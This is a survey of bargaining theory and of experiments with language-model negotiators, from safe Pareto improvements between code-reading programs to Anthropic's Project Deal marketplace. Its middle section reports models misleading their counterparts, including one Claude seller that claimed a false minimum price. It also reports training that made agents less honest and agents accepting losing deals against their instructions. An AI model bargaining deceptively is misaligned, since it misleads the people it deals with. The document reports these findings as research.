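Agents can also reduce the profit from unfairness by rejecting offers at random. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes this policy for a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. Always rejecting less than $5 would leave both with nothing if the proposer offered $4.99 and honestly thought it was fair, but always accepting would invite very low offers.

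Yudkowsky suggests accepting a low offer just rarely enough that the proposer can't expect to profit from it. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, while the responder still expects about $3.33. The table compares this policy with acceptance rates that Yudkowsky cites from an experiment with people.

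| Offer | Acceptance rate at which the proposer expects $5 | People's acceptance rate | Proposer's expected gain from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62.5% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish very low offers much more than the policy requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some responders are too lenient. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, so that a proposer expects $4.90 from them. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90% of the time, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than $5. The other responders would then have to reject low offers more often to make them unprofitable.

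Yudkowsky proposed the policy after Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no reason to lie about their utilities. The policy gives up some efficiency to remove the incentive to be unfair. In the swap of X and Y, suppose B considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal fair and A offers the Nash deal. B should accept with a probability just under 0.8 (20/25). A then expects slightly less than 20, and B expects about 10. Under Armstrong's lottery, A would expect the same and B would expect 12.5, but the lottery requires both agents to cooperate, whereas B can reject offers on its own.

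B also has to know how much A gains. Suppose B wrongly thinks that the Nash deal gives A only 22, perhaps because A pretended to have little use for the last few units of X. B then accepts with probability 20/22, or about 0.91. A gains 25 when B accepts, so it expects 22.7 from the unfair offer and only 20 from the fair one.

| What B believes about A | B's chance of accepting | A's expected gain from the Nash offer | A's gain from the Kalai–Smorodinsky offer |
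|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.80 | 20 | 20 |
| The Nash deal gives A 22 | 0.91 | 22.7 | 20 |
| The Nash deal gives A 28 | 0.71 | 17.9 | 20 |
| All A's gains are half their true size | 0.80 | 20 | 20 |
| A has no outside offer, when it has one worth 15 | 0.80 | 16 | 15 |

B does not need to know the scale of A's utility, because its policy depends only on the ratio between A's gains from the two deals. But a hidden outside offer changes that ratio. If A's disagreement payoff is 15 instead of 10, A gains 20 from the Nash deal and 15 from the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal, so B would have to accept the unfair offer no more than 75% of the time to make it unprofitable.

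B could protect itself by preparing for the worst case. If A's disagreement payoff might be as high as 20, B should accept the Nash offer at most two thirds of the time. This lowers B's own expected gain from such an offer from 10 to 8.3, even if A has no outside offer at all. If A's payoff might be as high as 30, B can't safely accept the Nash offer at all. (This holds B's idea of the fair deal fixed, although the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal would itself change if B knew about the outside offer.)

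Rejection must also be final. If A can repeat the offer once, B accepts one of the two offers with a probability of 96%, and A's expected payoff is 24.

The policy works as a deterrent only if A expects it. In the discussion of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026), a commenter suggested that capable agents would solve the problem this way. The author replied that an agent might commit to an unfair demand because it expected its opponent to follow a different policy. That is a good objection to relying on the policy to prevent clashes, but the policy would still limit the losses afterwards, since B would accept A's Nash offer most of the time.

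### Programs that can read each other's code

Negotiating programs may be able to limit their losses without agreeing on what is fair. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies games in which each principal submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting. In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3 respectively, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gets anything. This can happen if each principal expects the other's program to give way.

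A renegotiation program checks what the two original programs would do. If the original programs would clash and both renegotiation programs propose the same alternative that is better for both sides, such as slot 3, they carry it out. Otherwise, each program follows its original instructions. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off whatever strategies they started with. The agents keep their original demands and don't have to agree on a fairness rule.

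According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 giving an agent an extra, harmless goal, so that anyone who wanted to threaten the agent would threaten that goal instead of something important. Tobias Baumann named these "surrogate goals" in 2017, and Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed the more general concept of safe Pareto improvements.

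The programs still have to agree on an alternative. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list many outcomes it would accept instead of a clash. If the lists overlap, a selection method fixed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each list can also depend on the other program, because otherwise a program that added a modest fallback might end up with it when it could have had something better.

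Under DiGiovanni and colleagues' assumptions, each principal gets at least as much as it would from its least favourite efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this minimum is 1 for each principal. A program can safely list fallbacks that raise the other side's payoff only to this minimum, because such fallbacks give the other side no reason to bargain harder. They also show that the method can't guarantee more than the minimum, since principals with certain beliefs would be unwilling to list anything better for the other side.

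This guarantee is most useful when failed talks would be disastrous. In an example from *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024), two nations divide a territory worth 100 and would each lose 50 in a war. Under the guarantee, each nation does at least as well as if it had given up the whole territory, which is better than war.

In the swap of X and Y, the guarantee adds nothing, because each agent's least favourite deal on the contract curve gives it a gain of zero, the same as no trade. If the programs considered only the deals between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices, A would be sure of 20 and B of 12.5, as under Armstrong's proposal. But the principals would have to agree on this shorter list beforehand.

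The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Both principals know each other's utilities and possible strategies.
- They submit their programs independently, and each program can read and trust the other's code.
- Each principal believes that the other's program won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.
- If listing more fallbacks doesn't change a principal's expected utility, it lists them.

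The assumption about utilities is the most serious problem for agents with private information. If B has a hidden outside offer worth 35 instead of 20, an alternative that appears to give B a gain of 12.5 would leave it 2.5 worse off than no trade. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* suggests that extending the result to private information should be straightforward if programs can commit to disclose information conditionally, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier work. That seems plausible for facts that a program can verify, but not for a number that B's principal reports without evidence.

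Timing could also defeat the method. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, two AI systems each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either can see the other's commitment. The agenda also raises the possibility that agents will demand more to begin with if they expect renegotiation to make clashes less harmful. An opponent might therefore refuse to renegotiate unless it can tell that the demands would have been the same without renegotiation.

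Even finding a safe Pareto improvement can be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for deciding, in some settings, whether one exists, but proves that the problem is computationally hard in others. Research on how AI models handle safe Pareto improvements is at an early stage. CLR's agenda reports informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about them, and *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether models behave in ways that would rule them out.

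## Controlled experiments with language-model negotiators

Researchers who test a language model can write its utility into its instructions, for example by telling a seller the least it may accept. They then know the true gains from every deal, even if the agents lack that information. They can therefore measure separately whether the agents make a deal, how much of the possible gain it realises, and how the two sides split that gain.

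An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. A bicycle sale at $45 realises the whole gain but gives the seller only an eighth of it. The five-for-five swap of X and Y helps both sides but realises only half of the possible total.

### Haggling over one price

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models each haggle with a copy of themselves over ten cheap groceries and household goods. For a kilogram of rice, the researchers drew the seller's reservation price in each trial from between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's from between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named prices simultaneously and sent each other a message. If the bid reached the ask, they traded at the midpoint, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's game.

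Each model played 320 trials, 80 in each of four conditions. An agent knew either the other side's reservation price or only its range. The agents traded in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition, so they lost almost none of the possible gain. The table shows how they split the gain.

| Model | Buyer's share if both knew both prices | If only the seller did | If only the buyer did | If neither did |
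|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 71% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 71% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 67% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57% | 58% | 35% | 40% |

The agent that knew the other's limit got the smaller share of the gains. Theory predicts the opposite, because a seller who knows the buyer's limit can hold out for a price close to it. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the uninformed agent opened with a demanding offer and the informed agent moved towards it. If the rice is worth $1.50 to the seller and $2.70 to the buyer, an even split means a price of $2.10. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides and only the seller informed, the average result corresponds to a price of about $1.85, so the seller gains 35 cents and the buyer gains 85 cents.

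The near-even averages in the last column don't necessarily mean that individual splits were near even. When neither agent knows the other's limit, both still know that the other can accept $2.10, because the two ranges meet there. If every pair traded at $2.10, the average split would be even, but one side would get more than three quarters of the gain in a third of trials.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also plot each model's average gain over both roles and find all five close to half. This follows from arithmetic, because a model that plays against itself and nearly always trades must earn about half on average, however lopsided the individual trades are.

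GPT-5.2 then scored the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (openness against their own interest), with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. In the conditions where only one agent had both prices, that agent averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so it usually misled without lying outright. In one trial where neither agent was given the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its true one.

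The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. Yet misleading them didn't help the informed side, which still got the smaller share. The judge was also one of the five models tested, so small differences in honesty between models don't mean much.

### When walking away is the right answer

Trade was always worthwhile in those trials. The tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* also included cases where no trade should happen, because the seller's reservation price was higher than the buyer's. This was true for 200 of the 600 products. Five older models played each other and themselves in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Neither side knew the other's reservation price. The seller posted a price, and the two then alternated offers for up to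 ten rounds.

The table covers the 400 products worth trading.

| Model | Deals as buyer | Share of gain as buyer | Deals as seller | Share of gain as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 47% | 96% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 45% | 92% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 34% | 95% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 35% | 92% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 95% | 58% |

Bargaining hard didn't lose o3 many deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded quickly as a buyer but still closed the fewest deals. The instructions advised all the models to open aggressively and concede gradually, so the results partly show how well each model followed that advice.

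The seller got 51.5% of the gain when two copies of DeepSeek-V3 played each other and 67.7% when two copies of o3 did. Both pairs bargained over the same products with the same limits, so they can't have been following the same selection rule.

On the other 200 products, a high deal rate was a sign of failure, so a benchmark that only counted deals would have scored bad deals as successes. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a price below their own limit in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sellers did so in 9.5%.

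### What training does to the split

The same study trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. First, the models learned to imitate negotiations between copies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Then they learned by reinforcement learning, bargaining with GPT-4.1 and receiving rewards based on their results. The table shows the larger model's results as a seller facing GPT-4.1. The last column is the product of the other two and roughly measures how much of the available gain the seller earned overall.

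| Stage | Worthwhile trades completed | Seller's share when they traded | Seller's share of all available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | at most 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

After imitation training, this seller held out for better terms but lost so many trades that it probably earned less overall. Reinforcement learning then undid both changes. The outcome reward was the agent's share of the gain if it made a profitable deal, and zero if it walked away or accepted a loss, so the agent had no reason to prefer walking away to a losing deal.

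Before training, the smaller model accepted a losing price on 4% of the products not worth trading when it was selling to GPT-4.1. This rate fell to 0.5% after imitation and returned to 4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it hadn't met in training, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5%.

Reinforcement learning had a very different effect when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to increase its own share. Training only the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gain. Training only the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm. In one version, the average sale price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The trained agents also became less honest, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers.

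The opponents may explain much of the difference. A trainee did better by settling when it faced GPT-4.1, which held firm, and by demanding more when it faced the untrained Qwen3-8B, which conceded. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also used different starting models and rewards.

Training one model in both roles through self-play didn't produce an even split either. Prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer pairs traded, which reduced the total gain by up to 14% of the available amount. In one example, the trained agents' offers became more extreme while their messages stayed as bland as before. Neither study's reward counted the other side's gain, so there was little reason to expect the training to produce fairness.

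### Agreeing on a quantity and a payment

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests a supply contract that specifies the number of units a shop orders and the total it pays. A unit costs the seller $30 to make, and the shop can resell it for $60. Only the shop knows whether it expects to sell about 80 units or about 40.

An extra unit earns the pair $30 if it sells and loses them $30 if it doesn't. They should therefore make units until the last one has an even chance of selling, which means 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. Contracts for these quantities create expected gains of about $2,160 and $960 respectively, which the payment divides between the pair.

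Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations. In the 2,160 main negotiations, each model played against itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the possible gain. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly the midpoint between the two demand levels. A contract for 60 units would waste 17% of the gain when demand is high and 38% when it is low, so the pairs had to adjust the quantity by bargaining.

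Some agents accepted losing deals despite instructions to reject them. One side accepted a loss in 36.2% of negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents and in 20.0% of those between Qwen2.5-14B agents. The rate was zero for the three strongest models. In most of the losing deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from resale.

The instructions also told both agents how patient each was, using a discount factor δ as in Rubinstein's model. In that model, a buyer who makes the first offer should get

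(1 − δ_seller) / (1 − δ_buyer × δ_seller)

of the gain. With a δ of 0.4 for the buyer and 0.9 for the seller, that is 16%. With the values reversed, it is 94%. Liang and Xu's benchmark also allows for private demand and for negotiations in which the seller goes first.

| Buyer's δ, seller's δ | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Models playing themselves | Top models from different companies |
|---|---|---|---|
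| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40% | 46% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 71% | 81% |

The benchmark share rises by 78 percentage points between the two rows, while the share for models playing themselves rises by 31. Always splitting evenly would produce no change, so the models do respond to patience, but less than half as strongly as the theory predicts. An agent that started from an even split and adjusted it slightly according to which side was less patient could produce similar numbers.

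Individual models also differed widely from these averages. Buyers got 38% of the gain when GPT-5.2 played itself, 54% when Gemini 3 Pro did and 91% when Qwen3-Max did. Qwen3-Max fits poorly with Liang and Xu's claim that all nine models reached splits closer to even than the benchmark's extreme predictions. To average 91% over the four patience settings, its buyers must have got at least about 66% in the setting where the benchmark predicts 13%.

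Each model's share as a buyer or seller varied with its opponent. Gemini 3 Pro split the gain almost evenly with itself, but against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max it took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The differences between companies' models persisted when Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, so persuasive language can't fully explain them.

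A principal can also tell its agent to act more or less patient than the principal is. In Rubinstein's model, appearing more patient always helps. But when the principal's true δ was 0.9, five of the nine models earned more on average as buyers if their instructions gave a lower δ. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, with 15 negotiations per setting in each condition, so the benefit is probably overstated. The result is still a reason not to assume that an agent will use a number in its instructions the way bargaining theory does.

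The agents took almost three rounds on average, compared with a benchmark average of 1.25. If each round had reduced the gain by as much as the instructions said, delay and other losses would together have eliminated a third of the possible gain. Software can exchange offers in seconds, though, so Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

### Contracts with several terms

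Each added term in a contract gives agents another chance to create value or miss it. Suppose a landlord gains $30 from each extra month on a lease, and the tenant loses $10 worth of flexibility. Each extra month adds $20 to their total gain whatever the rent is, so an efficient contract has the longest lease allowed. To find that contract, the agents have to know how much each side values an extra month, not just the highest rent the tenant would pay and the lowest the landlord would accept.

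In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AgenticPay, around such contracts. Its 160 tasks cover online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Some have one buyer and one seller, and others have several of each. Every agent sees pictures and descriptions of the product, along with its own private values for the terms. Each of five models played both sides.

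Between 0.6% and 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, but the deals achieved on average 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5% of the efficient frontier in 21.2% of its deals, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4.

Even fewer deals were both efficient and balanced, at 8.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.1% for GPT-5.4 and no more than 8.9% for any model. The test for balance was generous. Liu and colleagues required the product of the two sides' shares of the largest joint gain to be at least 0.20, which on the frontier allows any split that gives each side at least about 28%.

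They also scored the outcomes by the sum, the minimum and the product of the two gains, with the largest possible joint gain set at 1. They assigned zero to failed negotiations and to deals that left one side worse off than it would have been without a deal. The fourth column below shows the smaller gain divided by the sum.

| Model | Sum of gains | Smaller gain | Smaller gain as a share of the sum | Product |
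|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.148 | 27% | 0.075 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.126 | 29% | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.119 | 29% | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.35 | 0.083 | 24% | 0.043 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.29 | 0.085 | 29% | 0.044 |
| Best possible | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

The side that did worse typically got little more than a quarter of the value the deal realised. That side was sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller, so GPT-5.4's buyers and sellers still had similar average scores, 34.9 and 32.8 out of 100. The near-even averages for one-price bargaining could also come from uneven deals.

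The table also suggests that many deals left someone worse off. Gemini's deals averaged 0.67 and almost none of its negotiations ran out of time, so its average over all tasks would have been close to 0.67 if every deal had been valid, but it was 0.54. For InternVL3-38B, the corresponding figures were about 0.52 and 0.29.

AgenticPay's headline score combines all three measures. An immediate deal that realises the whole gain but splits it 90 to 10 scores about 49 out of 100, while an even split of only 70% of the gain scores 59. Readers therefore can't tell from the best model's overall score of 42.3 whether its agents wasted value, divided it unevenly or failed to make valid deals.

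Before each message, the agents wrote down an estimate of the other side's reservation price and strategy. Removing this step lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 30.9 to 27.4 in tasks with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. Adding a more elaborate simulation of the opponent raised the score by only 1.4 points on a smaller set of tasks. The template for these estimates covered the other side's reservation price but not how it valued each term, which may partly explain why so many contracts were inefficient.

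### Trading chips in groups of three

None of these experiments shows whether people would have done better. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* put people and software in the same starting positions. Each game has three players and two to four colours of chip, and each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value for each of the other colours, drawn uniformly from 10 cents to $1.

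The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and each makes three proposals. If both other players accept a proposal, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

The study's statistical agent multiplies its gain from each proposal by the chance that somebody accepts. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to it, offering ten blue chips for ten green ones would gain it $3. Each of the other two players should accept if a blue chip is worth more than 50 cents to them, so the chance that at least one accepts is about 80%, and the expected gain is $2.41. Offering only eight blue chips for the ten green ones would raise the gain to $3.40 but lower the chance of acceptance to 66% and the expected gain to $2.24. If both players refuse the first offer, the agent rules out values above 50 cents per blue chip for either of them.

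The researchers had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three, then repeated the games with groups of language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and with groups of statistical agents. The benchmark was the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off.

The statistical agents realised 74% to 80% of it, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, people realised 59% and the language models up to 62%. GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

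GPT-4o and people realised similar gains but bargained differently. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that gave the other players much of the gain, and those players usually accepted. People's proposals looked fairer but were refused more often. The statistical agents asked for a lot and were often refused, yet they realised the largest gains, so a high acceptance rate is a poor sign of an efficient negotiator.

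The two language models date from 2024, and no group mixed people with software, so the results don't show how a current model would treat a human trader. The benchmark uses the utilitarian rule, which maximizes total gain, so a group that cared about equality might fall short of it on purpose, though probably not by 40%.

### Following a rule or landing near its outcome

An agent follows a selection rule if it uses the rule to choose its deal, so that its choice changes whenever the rule's outcome changes. An agent can also reach a deal close to that outcome for many other reasons, such as meeting halfway between two offers or picking a round number.

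A near-even split is particularly weak evidence. In both one-price experiments, the supply contract and AgenticPay, the parties can divide the gain with a payment, so the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all give an even split, as they did for the bicycle. Even exact fifty-fifty deals in these games couldn't show which of the three rules an agent was using, or whether it was using any of them.

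Some evidence suggests that the models were not following an equal-gains rule. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trials, an informed agent knew both reservation prices and could easily calculate the even split, yet informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers accepted 29% of the gain on average. A model following that rule shouldn't accept less because the other side is uninformed.

Roth and Malouf's players also divided their lottery tickets differently depending on what they knew. But the players who knew both prizes used this to argue for a fairer share, whereas the informed models ended up with worse terms.

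Liang and Xu's experiment is the closest of the five to a real test, because changing the patience values moves the theoretical prediction far from an even split. The results fit neither the full prediction nor a pattern of always splitting evenly. They also concern a theory of how self-interested parties bargain, so they don't show which rule a model would rate as fair.

A better test would use goods that the parties can't pay for in cash, as in the swap of X and Y. The researcher would tell both agents all the utilities and then change one feature at a time. The table shows how much X B keeps under each rule.

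| Rule | Original | B's utilities doubled | B may keep at most 2.5 X | B has an outside offer worth 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | anything from 0 to 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 3.47 |
| Egalitarian | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4.67 |

(In the fourth column, the egalitarian entry is the efficient deal closest to equal gains.)

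An agent might let B keep 2.5 units in the original version just because a quarter of the stock sounds reasonable. But if it also let B keep about 0.92 units under the limit and about 3.47 after the outside offer, its proposals would be hard to explain without the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. An agent that always halved both goods would propose five for five, which breaks the limit in the fourth column and is worse for B than the outside offer in the fifth.

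Researchers would need to examine each deal separately, since averages can hide opposite errors. They should also run the test with and without an instruction to follow a particular rule. An agent that fails even with the instruction may be unable to do the calculation. If it fails only without the instruction, it may not have a rule of its own. Once an agent passes when it can see every utility, hiding B's values would show how much of the agent's performance depends on information it won't usually have.

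Such a test would also need current models. The newest in these five studies are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones. Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues estimate that they spent about $1,000 in commercial model fees on their main comparison, including the judging.

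## Field experiments in which agents traded people's own belongings

When people trade their own belongings, researchers do not assign the items' values in advance. An agent has to ask its principal what each item is worth to them, and so does anyone who wants to judge the deal afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run two experiments in which agents traded its employees' belongings.

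Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-ads market that ran for a week in December 2025. In interviews that took less than ten minutes, Claude asked 69 volunteers from the San Francisco office what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers became the agents' instructions. Each participant had $100 to spend, which Anthropic later paid out as a gift card, adjusted for sales and purchases. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking the participants for approval.

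Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, the only one whose deals were carried out. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Participants answered a survey about the results of all four markets before they learned which one was real, and then met to exchange the goods.

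### What the stronger model was worth

The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference it made to have Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
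| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price when Opus sold, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus bought, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

Nobody knows the utilities, but if a seller sells the same item in two markets, her reservation price is the same in both, so the difference in price equals the difference in her gain. The prices don't reveal how large either gain was, so we can't tell whether a stronger agent would have moved an uneven split closer to equality or further from it.

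The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so two or three dollars was a noticeable fraction of a typical sale. Participants averaged almost three sales and three purchases per market, so the two price effects together came to roughly $15 a person.

Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, but the two averages cover different items, so the estimates that compare the same item are a better guide. Anthropic acknowledges that even those estimates may overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

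Some of the extra deals may have come at other participants' expense. If Opus agents simply made more trades possible, the two all-Opus markets should have produced more deals than the two mixed ones. The four markets produced 782 deals, 186 of them in the real market, which was all-Opus, so the other all-Opus market would have needed more than 205 for the all-Opus total to be higher. A person might therefore benefit from having a stronger agent even if people don't all benefit when everyone has one.

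### One bicycle, two prices

One of the items was a ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs. The buyer's agent had advertised for any kind of bicycle and said it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. Each side moved by $10, but that doesn't show how much either side gained.

In a mixed market, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. If all the agents respected their principals' limits, the seller's minimum was at most $38 and the buyer's maximum was at least $65, so the two had at least $27 to share. The table shows three invented pairs of limits that fit both sales.

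| Seller's limit | Buyer's limit | Gains at $65 (seller, buyer) | Gains at $38 (seller, buyer) | Price for equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $100 | $35, $35 | $8, $62 | $65 |
| $20 | $80 | $45, $15 | $18, $42 | $50 |
| $5 | $71 | $60, $6 | $33, $33 | $38 |

If the buyer's limit was no higher than the advertised $100, the equal-gains price could be anywhere from $32.50 to $69, so either sale could have split the gains equally. Opus got the seller $27 more than Haiku did, and the buyer paid the whole difference.

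A mediator could do better if it knew the limits themselves. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ordinary program code, not a language model, sets the price. The arbiter picks the midpoint between the seller's private floor and the buyer's private ceiling, or the catalogue price if that is lower than the ceiling. With a ceiling of $1,000 and a floor of $910, the price is $955, regardless of what the agents say. This is the Nash rule applied to declared limits, so the same buyer would pay only $930 by declaring a ceiling of $950.

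Sellers were asked for a minimum price in the Project Deal interviews. A useful limit would have been harder to get from buyers, who didn't yet know what was for sale. An agent can't infer from a buyer's $100 limit for the right bicycle how much that buyer would pay for a broken one.

When buyers compete, a fair division between the seller and the winning bidder depends on another unknown, which is how much the losing bidders would have paid. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as $20, but another buyer would have paid $64. At $65 she gains $45 compared with keeping the ruby, but only $1 compared with her next-best offer, which is her disagreement payoff.

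### Whether people noticed

In the survey, participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was 0.217 points higher with Opus on another seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.378). Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the bundle of items they had bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

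Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* says more bluntly that "the losers don't even notice". The survey is too small to establish this. A 17–11 split is compatible with anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80% of people truly preferring Opus, and 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer it to pass the usual test of significance. The satisfaction result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7.

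The fairness averages are harder to interpret, though they look more precise. An average of 4 could mean that every deal seemed balanced, or that some seemed unfair to one side and some to the other. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus user's good purchases and good sales could cancel out in the average. The satisfaction scores don't have this problem, but they also show no clear difference.

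Participants could compare the results of all four markets, which makes the lack of a clear preference more surprising. But the bundles contained different items, and getting the right item may matter more than saving $3 on it. People also value not having to haggle. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for agents will depend partly on how users weigh good decisions against saved effort. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

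Someone glad to be rid of a broken bicycle may be satisfied with $38, but she can't judge whether the price was fair without knowing how much the buyer gained. Participants could see the prices but not each other's gains. Roth and Murnighan's players were in a similar position when they didn't know the other side's prize, and they usually settled for half the tickets.

### Instructions to bargain hard

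One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another, who would be trading with coworkers, wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and identify which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference. Items from aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43), and aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others (p = 0.778). Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After allowing for this, Anthropic found a difference of about $1 (p = 0.275).

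That adjustment is right if the aggressive sellers owned better things. But if they named high prices as a tactic, it removes part of the effect that Anthropic wanted to measure. An asking price is also an instruction, and it may affect the result more than a request to be tough.

Anthropic notes that its finding is somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did. Liang and Xu cite the same work as evidence that the results of delegated negotiation vary substantially between principals. Participants in Project Deal also chose their own instructions, so the evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models, which were randomly assigned.

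### What an agent learns from a short interview

The participant who didn't want to seem like a haggler cared about his reputation as well as the money. An agent that got him the highest possible price might have left him worse off, but anyone comparing only prices would have counted this as a success.

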